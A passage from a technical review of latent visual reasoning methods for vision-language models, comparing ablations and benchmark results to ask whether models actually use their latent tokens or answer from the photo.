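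Viveiros and colleagues found that better latents do little for trained models, while *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* reports that they help an untrained one. Both findings can be true if training changes how the model processes its input. The model might learn to ignore the positions where latents appear, which would be silencing, or it might get better at reading the photo itself, leaving the latents with less to add. The pause-token result favours the second explanation on VisCoT, since a version never trained with latents also reached 79 percent.

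The rotation puzzle results suggest that the training objective alone does not cause models to bypass their latents. LanteRn was trained on these puzzles with the same kind of joint loss and still came to depend on oracle latents. Models trained with an objective that permits a bypass seem to learn one when the photo is enough to answer the question.

A direct test would give the same oracle latents to the untrained model and to each checkpoint of the jointly trained one, with latents from unrelated crops as a control. If the benefit were large at first and then shrank while accuracy without latents stayed the same, the training objective would be the likely cause of the bypass. If there were no benefit even at the start, the latents contained no information the model could use. Neither group has reported this experiment.

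Lin and colleagues come closest, holding the latents fixed and changing how the model reads them. They let LVR produce latents from the photo and question, then hid the question while it answered. Accuracy was 17.4 percent, against 48.0 percent when it could see everything. With the model's weights frozen, they then trained a small adapter to transform the stored latents before the model read them, which raised accuracy to 26.2 percent. They infer that the latents retain information about the question that the model doesn't normally extract.

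However, the adapter also helped when the latents came from another question about the same photo, raising accuracy from about 13.1 to 19.6 percent. This gain was 6.5 points, compared with 8.8 with the right latents, so only about 2.3 points of the improvement are specific to the question. The latents do hold some unread information, but most of the adapter's benefit came from something less specific, such as general facts about the photo.

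Models may also bypass their latents because these vectors are much larger than the inputs they learned to process. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Fill the GAP* that the hidden states Monet feeds back have about 4.7 times the norm of the vectors of an input image. Shrinking Monet's latents to the normal size, without retraining, raised its accuracy from 70.8 to 71.6 percent on HR-Bench 4K and from 61.3 to 63.3 percent on MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems.

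The size of the latents can't be the main cause of the bypass. The oracle latents of LVR and LanteRn come straight from the image encoder, so they should already have a normal size, yet they barely helped. The gains from rescaling are also small compared with the differences between evaluations of the same model. For example, Miao and colleagues report that Monet scores 7.2 points below the untuned model on MathVista, while *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* reports that it scores 3.7 points above.

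Miao and colleagues also provide some support for the data explanation. Their model, GAP, converts each latent into a vector that resembles an input image token before feeding it back. They had untuned Qwen2.5-VL try to answer each training question from the image eight times. GAP then trained with latent targets only on the questions that Qwen never got right, and on text alone for the rest. This raised accuracy by 1.3 points on HR-Bench 4K and 1.1 on MathVista, averaged over five evaluation runs, compared with a version that had latent targets for every question.

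GAP also makes some use of what its latents contain. Replacing their content with noise lowered its average on the two benchmarks from 72.1 to 69.7 percent, and turning the latents off lowered it to 70.3. Without latents, GAP still scored 2.0 points above the untuned Qwen2.5-VL.

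## Where do the gains come from if not from the latents' content?

Most of the tests so far treated a run of latents as one unit. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, split it into three parts and change them separately:

- slot contents: the vectors at the latent positions, which they call slots
- boundary markers: the tokens that open and close the run
- format: the presence of the run, its place in the chain and its length

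All three could raise accuracy, but only the slot contents could hold a picture.

### A model built to favour visual memory

Latents could fail a test just because training gave them poor content. Guo and colleagues therefore built a model, MVH (mesoscale visual hypotheses), whose latents have explicitly visual targets. They tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the 125,000 chains that Monet's developers had assembled and made 20 target vectors for each helper image. One target is the average of all the image tokens, and nine each average the tokens in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid. The other ten combine the image tokens most relevant to the question with some related tokens.

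Across V*, HR-Bench 4K and 8K, and MME-RealWorld-Lite, MVH averaged 67.8 percent after supervised training and 69.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The best versions of ILVR and Monet averaged 67.0 and 67.6 percent. Plain fine-tuning on the same chains averaged 65.8 percent, and the untuned model averaged 63.5 percent. MVH's latents vary more between questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet. Swapping MVH's latents therefore changes more than swapping latents that have collapsed.

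MVH is a less favourable case than it looks, because it trains with 20 latents but normally produces only eight when it answers. If it follows the order it learned, those eight are the overall average and seven of the nine grid cells, so it never produces the vectors chosen for the question. However, letting the supervised version produce all 20 didn't help (67.7 percent).

### Four tests of the contents

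Guo and colleagues replaced the slot contents with zeros, random noise or fixed vectors but kept the markers. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.7 points across two versions each of MVH, ILVR and Monet.

They also gave MVH a blank image along with the latents it had produced when the photo was visible. On the V* questions where it had produced valid latents, its accuracy was 0.845 with the photo, 0.228 with neither photo nor latents, and 0.276 with the saved latents alone. The latents therefore recovered little of what the photo provides:

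- share recovered = (0.276 − 0.228) ÷ (0.845 − 0.228) = 0.048 ÷ 0.617 = 0.078, or 7.8 percent

The difference is between 16 correct answers out of 58 and 13 out of 57. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the gap that the latents restored runs from −15.2 to 28.6 percent, so they could have restored a quarter of it or nothing. Like the earlier probe of Monet without its photo, the test uses an input the model never trained on.

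The next test replaces a question's latents with those from another question, the donor, while the photo stays visible. Some donor questions are about the same photo, so latents that held the detail needed for the donor question could make the model more likely to give that question's answer. The model gave the donor's answer in 5.3 to 12.7 percent of cases. The 25 percent chance rate that Guo and colleagues use for comparison is a poor baseline for a model that mostly answers correctly. A model that ignored the swap, got 68 percent right and spread its errors evenly over three wrong options would pick the donor's option about 11 percent of the time. The observed rates are therefore about what we'd expect if the swap did nothing.

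The last test uses questions that a model normally answers correctly but misses when the researchers ban the markers, which also removes the latents. The researchers then let the model produce the markers with nothing between them. With these empty markers, MVH and ILVR correctly answered 78 to 100 percent of the questions they had missed, depending on the version and benchmark. Monet after reinforcement learning correctly answered 0 to 62 percent, but only 61 questions qualified across all four benchmarks.

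That recovery rate has no baseline. It covers only questions the model got right in one run and wrong in another, so some other harmless change to the run might also recover many of them. Comparing overall scores avoids this problem. On TextVQA, where the model writes its own answers to questions about text in photos, the supervised version of MVH scored about 81.7 with its latents and 80.9 with the markers alone.

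The latents' content can matter in other settings. *Out of Sight, Into Memory* (2026) tests latents that store regions of very large satellite or aerial images, where the model otherwise has only a small overview of the scene. When the researchers substituted latents from another region or image, keeping the format and number of tokens fixed, accuracy fell below its level with no latents at all. The original latents hold detail that the overview lacks, whereas the models that Guo and colleagues tested could still see the photo.

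### Markers and format

Guo and colleagues report how far accuracy drops after each change. Subtracting those drops from the normal scores gives these averages for the four benchmarks:

| Model | Normal | Contents replaced | Latents and markers banned | Markers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, supervised | 67.8 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 9.3 |
| MVH, after reinforcement learning | 69.7 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 31.9 |
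| ILVR, alignment stage | 66.6 | 66.3 | 53.7 | 1.5 |
| ILVR, free-running stage | 67.0 | 66.4 | 55.6 | 66.9 |
| Monet, supervised | 66.5 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 65.7 |

With latents and markers banned, four of the six models score below the untuned Qwen2.5-VL (63.5). The markers therefore mostly recover the loss caused by banning something the models learned to produce. The gain is relative to the same model in an unfamiliar format, not to a model that never had latents.

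The most accurate model, MVH after reinforcement learning, does as well without its latents. It averages 69.9 percent with latents and markers banned and 69.7 percent with them allowed. Its 6.2-point gain over the untuned model must therefore come from changes to its weights.

Monet is a partial exception to the conclusion that the latents' contents don't matter. Replacing them lowered the supervised version's accuracy by 2.7 points, nearly all of its 3.0-point lead over the untuned model, with drops on all four benchmarks. Some of this could be because the replacement disrupted the model, since replacing latents with zeros severely affected a supervised version of Monet in the earlier tests on VisCoT.

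The effect of zeroed markers is easier to explain. In nearly every V* run with zeroed markers, the supervised MVH and the first-stage ILVR opened one block of latents after another and never reached an answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the markers are learned signals for entering and leaving latent mode. This is convincing for these models, but the failures show only that the models need the markers to work properly, not that having markers makes them more accurate.

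A further test used 57 V* questions with a pair of markers placed directly after the prompt. The supervised MVH got 79 percent right with its own markers and close to none with unused special tokens in their place. Adding latent positions between the unused tokens restored much of the accuracy, perhaps because the positions made the sequence look more like the training chains.

An empty pair of markers is enough, probably because the text after a helper image in training describes what the image shows. The closing marker could therefore prompt the model to report a detail, which it can read from the photo.

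### Equal accuracy, different dependence

The six models score between 80 and 83 percent on V*, but zeroing the markers lowers their scores by anywhere from 0 to 65 points on average. A model's dependence on the markers can also change within one training run. Zeroing them makes ILVR's score collapse after its first training stage but has little effect after its second. Mirage shows the same shift, losing 62.6 points after its first stage and 0.2 after its second. The supervised version of LVR loses 21.7 points.

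Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the training targets. MVH and first-stage ILVR train their latents to match image features, so the model learns to switch into a visual mode at the marker. Monet trains its latents to match a teacher's hidden states, and its model does not learn this switch.

Teacher forcing is another possible cause. The supervised MVH and the first stages of ILVR and Mirage were trained with oracle latents as inputs, and these are the three that collapse. Monet and the second stages of ILVR and Mirage were trained on latents they produced themselves, which may have made them tolerant of unusual inputs around the markers. Training one model on the same targets with and without teacher forcing would distinguish the two causes.

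### Where the model looks

Latents might also help by focusing the model on part of the photo. Guo and colleagues measure how widely attention spreads over the image tokens by its entropy, which is lower when attention is narrower:

- attention gap = entropy at the answer positions − entropy at the latent positions

The gap peaks at 1.90 to 2.43 in the late layers of MVH and ILVR but stays below 1 in Monet. With natural logarithms, a gap of 2.43 means that attention covers about one-eleventh as many tokens at the latent positions as at the answer (e^2.43 ≈ 11).

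To test whether this focus affects answers, they removed the latents and markers and changed how the answer positions spread their attention over the photo. They used V* questions that each model had solved only with latents. In one condition, they copied the pattern of attention from the latent positions. In the others, they concentrated attention equally narrowly on random places, or on the region that holds the answer. These are the percentages of questions the models then got right:

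| Model | Pattern from the latents | Random places | Correct region | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, supervised | 47 | 42 | 60 | 45 |
| MVH, after reinforcement learning | 39 | 33 | 56 | 18 |
| ILVR, alignment stage | 36 | 33 | 49 | 78 |

The models' own attention pattern beat attention to random places by only three to six points, and every confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Attention to the correct region beat attention to random places by 16 to 23 points, so attending there helps, but there is no good evidence that the latents locate that region.

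Even the recovery of 36 to 47 percent is weak evidence for the attention explanation. The test used only questions that the models had answered wrongly without latents, so switching to another option at random would correct a third of the answers on four-option questions and all of them on two-option questions. The test also doesn't measure how many correct answers the new attention pattern might spoil.

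Attention to the right region doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, the ReaLVR model gave the relevant region about twice as much attention as background areas of the same size, and the pattern was similar whether its answer was right or wrong.

### Extra computing steps

Like a pause token, each latent gives the model another pass through all its layers before it answers. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) traces pause tokens to work from 2024, in which they improved a language model's reasoning. A pause token can collect information from earlier positions and hold an intermediate result, even though its input is always the same. Latents could do more, because each one starts from the result of the previous one, which allows a longer chain of computation.

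There is little evidence that MVH needs the extra steps. Varying the number of latents between 4 and 20 changed its average accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and producing only the markers, with no latents between them, recovered most of the qualifying questions. LanteRn did no better than the pause-token version that Viveiros and colleagues trained, which could mean that extra steps produce the whole gain or that neither kind of token adds anything.

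GAP, however, did benefit from more latents. Miao and colleagues report that its accuracy on HR-Bench 4K rose from 69.38 percent with no latents to 73.75 percent with 64, or 35 more correct answers out of 800. On MathVista, accuracy peaked at 16 latents. The rise on HR-Bench 4K could come from extra computation or from more room for visual detail. GAP had done worse when noise replaced its latents. Training GAP with 64 pause tokens would show how much of the 4.4-point gain comes from extra computation.

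### Ordinary fine-tuning

A model with latents is also trained on thousands of extra visual questions. Plain fine-tuning gained 2.3 points over the untuned model, compared with 4.3 for the supervised MVH. Adding GRPO to plain fine-tuning raised the score to 66.9 percent, a total gain of 3.4 points, compared with 6.2 for MVH at the end of its training. These comparisons only roughly separate the effect of the extra training from that of the latents, because Guo and colleagues took both plain-tuning scores from earlier work and the reinforcement learning data differed.

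Ordinary training had a larger effect on CoMT, a benchmark whose tasks involve creating, deleting, selecting and updating visual content. Dong and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL scored 38.8 percent untuned, 53.0 after training on answers alone, 55.8 after training on text chains, and 60.8 after ILVR training. Training on answers alone therefore produced 14.2 points of ILVR's 22.0-point gain. When Guo and colleagues trained ILVR themselves, it reached only 57.0 percent, which cuts its lead over text chains from 5.0 points to 1.2.

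Some of the gains that need explaining may not exist. Park and colleagues evaluated the published models alongside the untuned model and a version tuned on VisCoT without latents:

| Model | V* | MMVP | BLINK | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.6 | 70.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| Tuned without latents | 80.6 | 74.7 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
| LVR | 81.2 | 71.0 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| Monet | 79.1 | 70.7 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
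| SkiLa | 77.5 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 44.7 |
| UniVLR | 82.7 | 70.0 | 50.2 | 51.8 |

The untuned model scores 3.2 points higher on V* here than in the evaluations by Monet's developers, and Monet scores about four points lower, so Monet's lead of 6.9 points becomes a deficit of 0.5. All four latent models do worse than the untuned model on BLINK. Differences in prompts and scoring rules between research groups seem to matter as much as the latents do.

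### Learning from images, answering in text

Helper images might improve a model during training and then be unnecessary. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, build a method on this idea, called V2T. A teacher, based on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, learns from about 23,000 chains that alternate text with helper images. A student then receives the original picture, the question and the text of the chain, but no helper images. It learns to give each next word the same probability as the teacher, which can see them. Where a helper image corresponds to part of the original, the student also learns to attend to that part:

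- total loss = text loss + 0.1 × mismatch in word probabilities + 0.5 × mismatch in attention

The finished student reasons only in text. These are average scores on ten tests from HR-Bench, V*, BLINK and POPE, a benchmark of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture:

| Version | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.8 |
| Tuned on the text of the chains | 56.2 |
| Teacher, tuned on text and helper images | 54.9 |
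| V2T without the attention loss | 57.1 |
| V2T | 61.8 |
| V2T plus GRPO | 63.4 |

Published latent models scored lower in the same evaluation, with LVR at 56.7 percent and Monet at 55.7. V2T shows that a text-only model can beat latent models, but its results don't support better wording as the source of the gain. Matching the teacher's word probabilities alone left the student slightly below the untuned model, and adding the attention loss raised its score by 4.7 points. On 100 visual search questions, the student's attention overlapped more with the correct region than the text-tuned model's did (0.269 against 0.215, where 1 is a perfect match).

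The result is fragile. Yang and colleagues tried four combinations of the two loss weights, and three of them averaged 56.2 to 56.7 percent, below the untuned model. They trained each version only once, so the successful combination may have done well partly by chance.

On held-out puzzles of the same types as those in the training data, V2T scored 75.5 percent and its teacher scored 61.2 percent. The teacher was at a disadvantage because it was trained with helper images but had to answer without them. Yang and colleagues don't report a score on these puzzles for the model tuned only on text, so it's unclear how much the images contributed.

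V2T sometimes writes that it is looking at a "zoomed-in view", though it has no way to zoom. In one example, the untuned model gives the wrong colour for a distant traffic light, while V2T describes an imaginary enlargement and gets the colour right. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) trains for this behaviour. Its teacher model receives crops and zooms but must describe them as mental operations, without mentioning the extra images.

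### Which explanations the experiments separate

For MVH and ILVR, the experiments isolate the effect of the latents' contents, which contribute little to the gains. They also separate the effect of the markers from that of the positions between them, but only in models trained with both. They don't distinguish the effect of focused attention from that of any change that makes a model reconsider a wrong answer.

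These results also don't show whether training with latents helps a model that could answer without them. After reinforcement learning, MVH keeps its full accuracy with latents banned, but there is no identical model trained without latents for comparison. The placeholder model that Li and colleagues trained alongside CapImagine is the closest to such a control, and it roughly matched Monet on most benchmarks. A full test would require training copies of one model on the same chains, each with latents, empty marker pairs, pause tokens or text alone, and evaluating them all the same way.

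## Can training make a model depend on its latents?

A model that can answer from the photo gains little by learning to use its latents. Some developers now penalise a model whose predictions stay the same without its latents. Others block the direct route from the photo to the answer, so that visual information has to pass through the latents. Both approaches can make answers depend on the latents, but that doesn't guarantee better answers.

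### Penalising a model that ignores its latents

*Mental Imagery That Matters* (NeurIPS 2026) starts by measuring the problem in Mirage, SkiLa, CoVT and Monet. For each model, the team recorded its chains on 100 questions, fed them back in and measured the log-probability of the model's own answer. They then altered either the latents or the written reasoning in one of three ways:

- drop: remove the content
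- cross: replace it with content from another question's chain
- shuffle: keep the model's own blocks but put them in the wrong places

In most cases, altering the text hurt performance much more than altering the latents. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the written reasoning often already states the answer, as in Mirage's chains for maze tasks.

For Mirage, the team also plotted each answer's log-probability after the change against its value before, and fitted a line. They treat a slope near 1 as a sign of little effect. Dropping the latents gave a slope of 0.87 and dropping the text gave 0.59. Crossing gave 0.94 for latents and 0.92 for text, so by this measure even reasoning from the wrong question looks almost harmless. But the slope can miss damage that is the same for every question, since it would still be 1 if every log-probability fell by 2.

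Their training method, AnchorSim, begins with a Qwen2.5-VL 7B that has already learned to write Mirage-style chains with eight latents per run. For each stretch of text in a chain, the model predicts the next words twice, once normally and once with all earlier latents masked. The loss rewards a difference between the two predictions:

- anchoring loss = −JSD(prediction with latents, prediction without latents)
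- distillation loss = JSD(teacher's prediction, prediction with latents)
- total loss = distillation loss + λ × anchoring loss

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of probabilities is the average of their KL divergences from their midpoint. In the harbour example, if the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 with its latents and 0.6 without them, and one other colour has the remaining probability, the JSD is about 0.063. It would be zero if the latents made no difference.

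The anchoring loss on its own doesn't favour correct answers. Latents that lowered the probability of "red" from 0.6 to 0.3 would give a JSD of 0.046, so the model would also be rewarded for being misled. The teacher, which is meant to prevent this, is a slow-moving average of the model being trained, like ILVR's momentum teacher, but with the correct answer in its prompt. Given the student's latents, it predicts the text that should follow, and the student learns to match those predictions. But the teacher can use the answer to write sensible reasoning without the latents, so only the anchoring loss pushes the model to use them.

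The formula for the masked prediction hides only the latents, but the paper's introduction describes masking the visual inputs as well. If training also hid the photo, the model could widen the gap by relying on the photo and still ignore its latents.

These are the percentages of correct answers on some of the nine benchmarks, with the average for all nine:

| Benchmark | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Interleaved tuning only | AnchorSim |
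|---|---|---|---|
| VSP (mazes) | 9.3 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| CoMT | 39.5 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| CV-Bench, 3D questions | 73.3 | 77.3 | 86.4 |
| SAT-Real | 59.7 | 65.3 | 68.7 |
| V* | 77.5 | 79.1 | 82.7 |
| MMVP | 74.0 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| BLINK | 55.5 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Average of nine | 48.9 | 59.7 | 62.4 |

Interleaved tuning accounts for 10.8 of the 13.5 points gained, and 9.1 of those 10.8 come from VSP and CoMT, which were both in the training mixture. On the other seven benchmarks, interleaved tuning raised the average by 2.1 points and AnchorSim added 2.8. So AnchorSim's own contribution is small but fairly broad, with the largest gain on questions about depth and distance.

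Some of the 2.7-point gain in the overall average could come from the extra pass through the training data, which the interleaved model didn't get. The best evidence that the anchoring loss helps is that adding it to the distillation loss raised the score on V* by 4.2 points, or eight questions. This is more than AnchorSim's lead over interleaved tuning on V*, so distillation alone seems to have added nothing there.

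### Does AnchorSim use its latents?

When the team repeated the drop and shuffle tests, AnchorSim's answers were more sensitive to its latents than the interleaved model's answers were to its own. The gap between the latent and text slopes shrank by 61 percent under drop and by 44 percent under shuffle. Under cross, the slopes stayed close to 1 for both models, which the team attributes to a nearly uniform fall that the slope doesn't reflect.

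A better test lets the model react to the change. The team altered the first run of latents, or the text right after it, and had the model regenerate everything that followed. They masked the latents instead of removing them, because if they were removed, the model could produce new ones.

Altering the latents changed 15 to 17 percent of the interleaved model's answers without lowering its accuracy, but it changed 29 to 37 percent of AnchorSim's answers and lowered its accuracy by up to 9 points. Altering the text changed about the same number of answers in both models, so AnchorSim isn't just less stable in general. In this test, AnchorSim scored 60 percent with its chain intact and the interleaved model scored 52, so AnchorSim's largest drop in accuracy was about the size of its lead.

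AnchorSim's loss directly rewards predictions that change when the latents are masked, so the masking result is partly expected. The cross and shuffle tests are fairer because the model never trained on them. Even so, accuracy fell by at most nine points, so most of the changed predictions offset each other or replaced one wrong answer with another.

The team defines the content of the latents as information that depends on the image and is relevant to the answer, which would include a hint as simple as "red". They do not claim that the latents hold pictures.

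### Removing the other route

Park and colleagues don't try to persuade the model to use a latent state. Their model, CVRR, deletes everything else that carries information about the photo before the answer begins:

1. The photo and question pass through the first 20 layers of Qwen2.5-VL 7B as usual.
2. Layer 21 processes them once. CVRR keeps its hidden states at the question's positions as a starting state, and its hidden states at the image tokens as a fixed record of the photo.
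3. Layer 21 runs three more times, now with a small set of trainable weights. Each time, it receives the latest question state next to the same image vectors. The next state is the average of the old state and the layer's output.
4. CVRR deletes the image vectors and the stored results of processing the photo.
5. The remaining layers produce the answer from the final question state. The layers below can draw only on a version of the question processed without the photo.

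The latent state consists of one vector for each token in the question, and layer 21, in the middle of the network, updates these vectors repeatedly. Unlike Mirage, the model adds no positions to the sequence and feeds nothing back to its input.

To choose where the loop starts, Park and colleagues used pairs of examples with the same question but different photos and answers. At each layer, they swapped the image vectors of one example for those of the other and measured how much the answer shifted. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and then declined, because the later layers draw less on the image tokens.

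Training adjusts only the small set of weights in layer 21, about 0.035 percent of the total. It uses VisCoT's 438,000 questions and computes the loss only on the answer. Scores are percentages of correct answers. On MMVP, a pair of images counts as correct only if the model answers the question correctly for both.

| Model | V* | MMVP pairs | BLINK | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.6 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
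| Tuned on the same questions, no latents | 80.6 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
| CVRR | 81.2 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.7 |
| Best score among six latent models retrained without a bypass | 39.8 | 2.7 | 38.8 | 33.1 |

CVRR got one more V* question right than ordinary tuning and three more than the untuned model. It beat ordinary tuning by about two points on both BLINK and MME-RealWorld-Lite, but was still 4.1 points below the untuned model on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Making the latent state necessary therefore did little harm to accuracy but didn't clearly improve it.

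### Why the other latent models failed

The six retrained models included LVR, Monet, SkiLa and UniVLR. Park and colleagues kept each model's way of making latents and its training losses, but removed the image vectors before the answer. All six fell to 35.6–39.8 percent on V*. The untuned model's upper layers score 35.6 percent when they receive only the question's text, so the six models had learned to pass on almost nothing about the photo.

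Added latents can still carry what an answer needs from the photo, as LIVR's did fairly well on one task. The six models had a harder job than CVRR because their latents had to carry all the visual information, while CVRR's question state already contained most of what it needed.

Park and colleagues showed this before they built CVRR. They took the hidden states from an intermediate layer of the untuned model and passed different parts of them to the layers above. The model scored 75.9 percent, apparently on V*, with all the image and question vectors, and 75.4 percent with the question vectors alone. By that layer, the question vectors hold nearly all the visual information the model needs for these answers. When CVRR started from a question state formed without the photo, it scored 37.2 percent on V*, no better than the six other models, even though it could still read the image vectors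 in the loop.

### What the loop adds

Park and colleagues retrained CVRR with parts missing:

| Version | V* | MMVP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full CVRR, four passes through layer 21 | 81.2 | 52.7 |
| Two passes | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| One pass, no loop | 75.4 | 22.7 |
| Four passes, image vectors removed from the loop | 69.1 | 18.0 |
| Loop without its trained weights | 76.4 | 32.7 |
| Starting state formed without the photo | 37.2 | 2.0 |

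Removing the image vectors from the loop lowered the score by 12.0 points on V* and 34.7 on MMVP pairs. These figures overstate what re-reading the photo contributes, because a loop without the image does worse than a single pass. The full loop scored 5.8 points higher than a single pass on V*, or 11 questions, and 30.0 points higher on MMVP pairs.

The MMVP result also limits the claim that the question state already holds the visual information. With one pass, CVRR got 22.7 percent of these pairs of similar-looking images right, compared with 47.3 percent for the untuned model. The untuned model evidently still takes fine detail from the image tokens in its upper layers. CVRR cuts those layers off from the image, and its loop gives the question state extra passes to take in image information first. One extra pass raised the score to 50.7 percent, so much of the loop's effect may be to repair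 the damage from the cut.

Adding more passes didn't keep improving accuracy. Versions trained with three, six and eight passes scored 79.6, 78.5 and 80.1 percent on V*, differences of a few questions.

### Dependence by construction

The final state is the answer's only source of information about the photo, so replacing it has to change the answer. Swapping in the state from another example lowered accuracy on V* from 81.2 to 14.0 percent. A blank image lowered it to 36.1 percent and noise to 35.6 percent. Park and colleagues say the design guarantees this dependence.

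Another of their tests confirms that the image affects the answer only through the final state, but its result couldn't have come out differently. They took MMVP pairs and gave the model the final state from the other image in the pair, with the same question. Accuracy fell from 73.3 to 26.7 percent. With the question fixed, that state is the only input that differs between the two images, so the model must answer as if it had the other image. The two images have opposite answers to a two-option question, so every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong one becomes right, which gives exactly 100 − 73.3 = 26.7 percent.

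Park and colleagues ran a more informative test by mixing parts of the loop, pairing a question state from one image with the image vectors of its counterpart. Correct image vectors pulled a wrong starting state towards the right answer, and wrong image vectors pulled a correct state away from it. The effect was 14.8 points in each direction compared with runs in which the question couldn't draw on the image vectors. This shows that the loop uses information from the photo and that this information changes the answer.

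They also blocked parts of the photo at each pass and report that the regions that matter shift from one pass to the next. This evidence is weaker because the average effect of blocking a region was indistinguishable from zero, so random variation could explain why the maps for successive passes differed (their average cosine similarity was about 0.36).

CVRR shows that a model can keep its visual ability when all visual information has to pass through one state, but that state need not be a mental image. It begins as the question's ordinary representation, which an untuned vision-language model also forms, and the training never requires it to represent a scene that isn't in the photo. On BLINK's jigsaws, where picturing the finished photo should help, CVRR scored 62.7 percent and the untuned model scored 67.3. CVRR also did worse on counting (70.0 against 74.2) and on IQ-test puzzles (28.0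 against 30.0). Its best result on BLINK was 90.9 percent on spatial relations, up from 84.6, but ordinary tuning reached the same score.

The method works best on models similar to Qwen2.5-VL. With InternVL3 9B, the restricted route scored 75.9 percent and the normal route 75.4, and swapping the state lowered the score by 57.1 points. With three Gemma models, the swap lowered it by only 7.3 to 20.2 points. Those models scored between 40 and 48 percent with the restricted route, not far above chance, so their scores had less room to fall.

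### Blocking the photo only during training

A milder approach, used in LIVR, blocks the photo during training and restores it afterwards. Two later methods also do this, and each adds more guidance about what the latents should do.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) describe RIS, which has five latents, in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*. They built 96,000 training examples in which a language model splits a question into two to four steps, each with a box around a region of the photo and a description of what is there. For the harbour photo, a step might mark the boat and describe it as small and red. The model first learns to write these steps as text. Training then replaces the written steps with latents one at a time, while two small decoders check that each latent still predicts the right box and description. Any latents left over are trained only on the answer.

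In the last phase of training, a mask randomly blocks the model from using the photo and the question when it produces the answer. The masking rate rises from 30 to 100 percent, so the model comes to rely on the latents. In normal use, the photo is available again.

| Benchmark | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Tuned on the written steps | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 76.65 | 78.25 | 83.75 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.30 | 70.58 | 73.23 |
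| HR-Bench 8K | 64.33 | 64.70 | 68.52 |
| MMVP | 63.49 | 66.80 | 73.55 |
| BLINK | 54.94 | 56.25 | 60.60 |

RIS's average gain of 4.6 points is one of the better-controlled gains because the evaluation includes a model tuned on the same steps in text. The gain is largest on MMVP, but the baseline score there looks doubtful. The same untuned model scored 74.0 percent on MMVP in the AnchorSim evaluation, slightly above RIS's score here.

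Cui and colleagues report that removing the mask from training hurt accuracy more than removing any other component, and they present this as evidence that the answers depend on the latents. Without the mask, the latents also became much more alike, both across questions and within a single question. These results show that the mask is useful in training and helps prevent latent collapse, but not how much the finished model relies on its latents once it can use the photo again.

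*LUT* (Latent Utility Training), published in August 2026, uses the mask only to make training targets. A teacher model learns to answer under restrictions like LIVR's. The developers then score each set of teacher latents with the untuned model:

- utility = log-probability of the correct answer with the teacher's latents − log-probability with random vectors of the same size

They discard the lowest 6.5 percent and train a fresh copy of the untuned model to reproduce the rest while it can see the photo. A final stage of reinforcement learning gives larger updates to latents that receive more attention from the answer.

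The score sets a low bar. When the developers tried keeping only latents that did better than random vectors, about a quarter dropped out.

LUT averaged 69.96 percent across V*, both versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld-Lite. Untuned Qwen2.5-VL averaged 62.87, and the same model trained on the same data without latents, also with reinforcement learning, averaged 68.88. The latents therefore accounted for 1.1 points of the 7.1-point gain. Their advantage was one question on V* and was clearest on MME-RealWorld-Lite, at 2.2 points.

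When the answer was prevented from drawing on the latents, LUT's average fell by 1.8 points to 68.15, below that of the model trained without latents. The loss was largest on V*, at six questions. But this test has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones that skipped the latents. LUT's student could also draw on the photo throughout training, so nothing in that stage penalised it for bypassing the latents.

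### Training latents on the right evidence

ReaLVR, the method in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (September 2026), leaves the photo visible and doesn't penalise the model for ignoring its latents. Its developers, mostly at Amazon, blame LVR's reinforcement learning stage, where the latents no longer have visual targets and get only a reward for the final answer. That reward doesn't identify which latents helped or what visual evidence they should have kept.

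ReaLVR adds a visual loss to the reinforcement learning stage. The model produces its own latents, and training compares each one with the average of the image tokens in the relevant region and with similar averages from 16 other examples:

- margin = similarity to the relevant region − similarity to the closest irrelevant one
- loss = weight × max(0, 0.5 − margin)

If a latent has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the boat and 0.4 to the closest region from another photo, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.2 times the weight. The weight is higher for latents that the correct answer attends to more than the model's wrong answers do. Gradients flow back through the whole sequence of latents, so the loss changes how the model produces them.

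Of the tests so far, the dependence test is the most like the harbour example. The developers edited photos so that the correct answer changed, for instance by recolouring an object. They then gave the model the original photo and question but replaced its latents with those it had produced for the edited photo. This raised the share of answers that matched the edited photo by 46.8 percentage points in ReaLVR, but by only 5.8 points in LVR after reinforcement learning. Latents from an unrelated image had almost no effect in either model.

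This is strong evidence that the content of ReaLVR's latents can change an answer even when the photo contradicts it. Swapping only four of the eight latents raised the share by 35.2 points when the developers chose the positions that the correct answer favoured, and by 21.5 points when they chose at random. But the latents might still hold only the conclusion "green" and not the boat's appearance.

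The gains in accuracy are much smaller. On five benchmarks, ReaLVR averaged 63.7 percent, compared with 60.4 for LVR after reinforcement learning and 62.9 for ILVR. It improved most over LVR on MMVP, from 64.2 to 72.0 percent, and gained about two points on each of the others. The comparison doesn't include an untuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which scored 70.3 percent on MMVP in the evaluation by Park and colleagues. ReaLVR may therefore mostly be recovering accuracy that LVR's training had lost.

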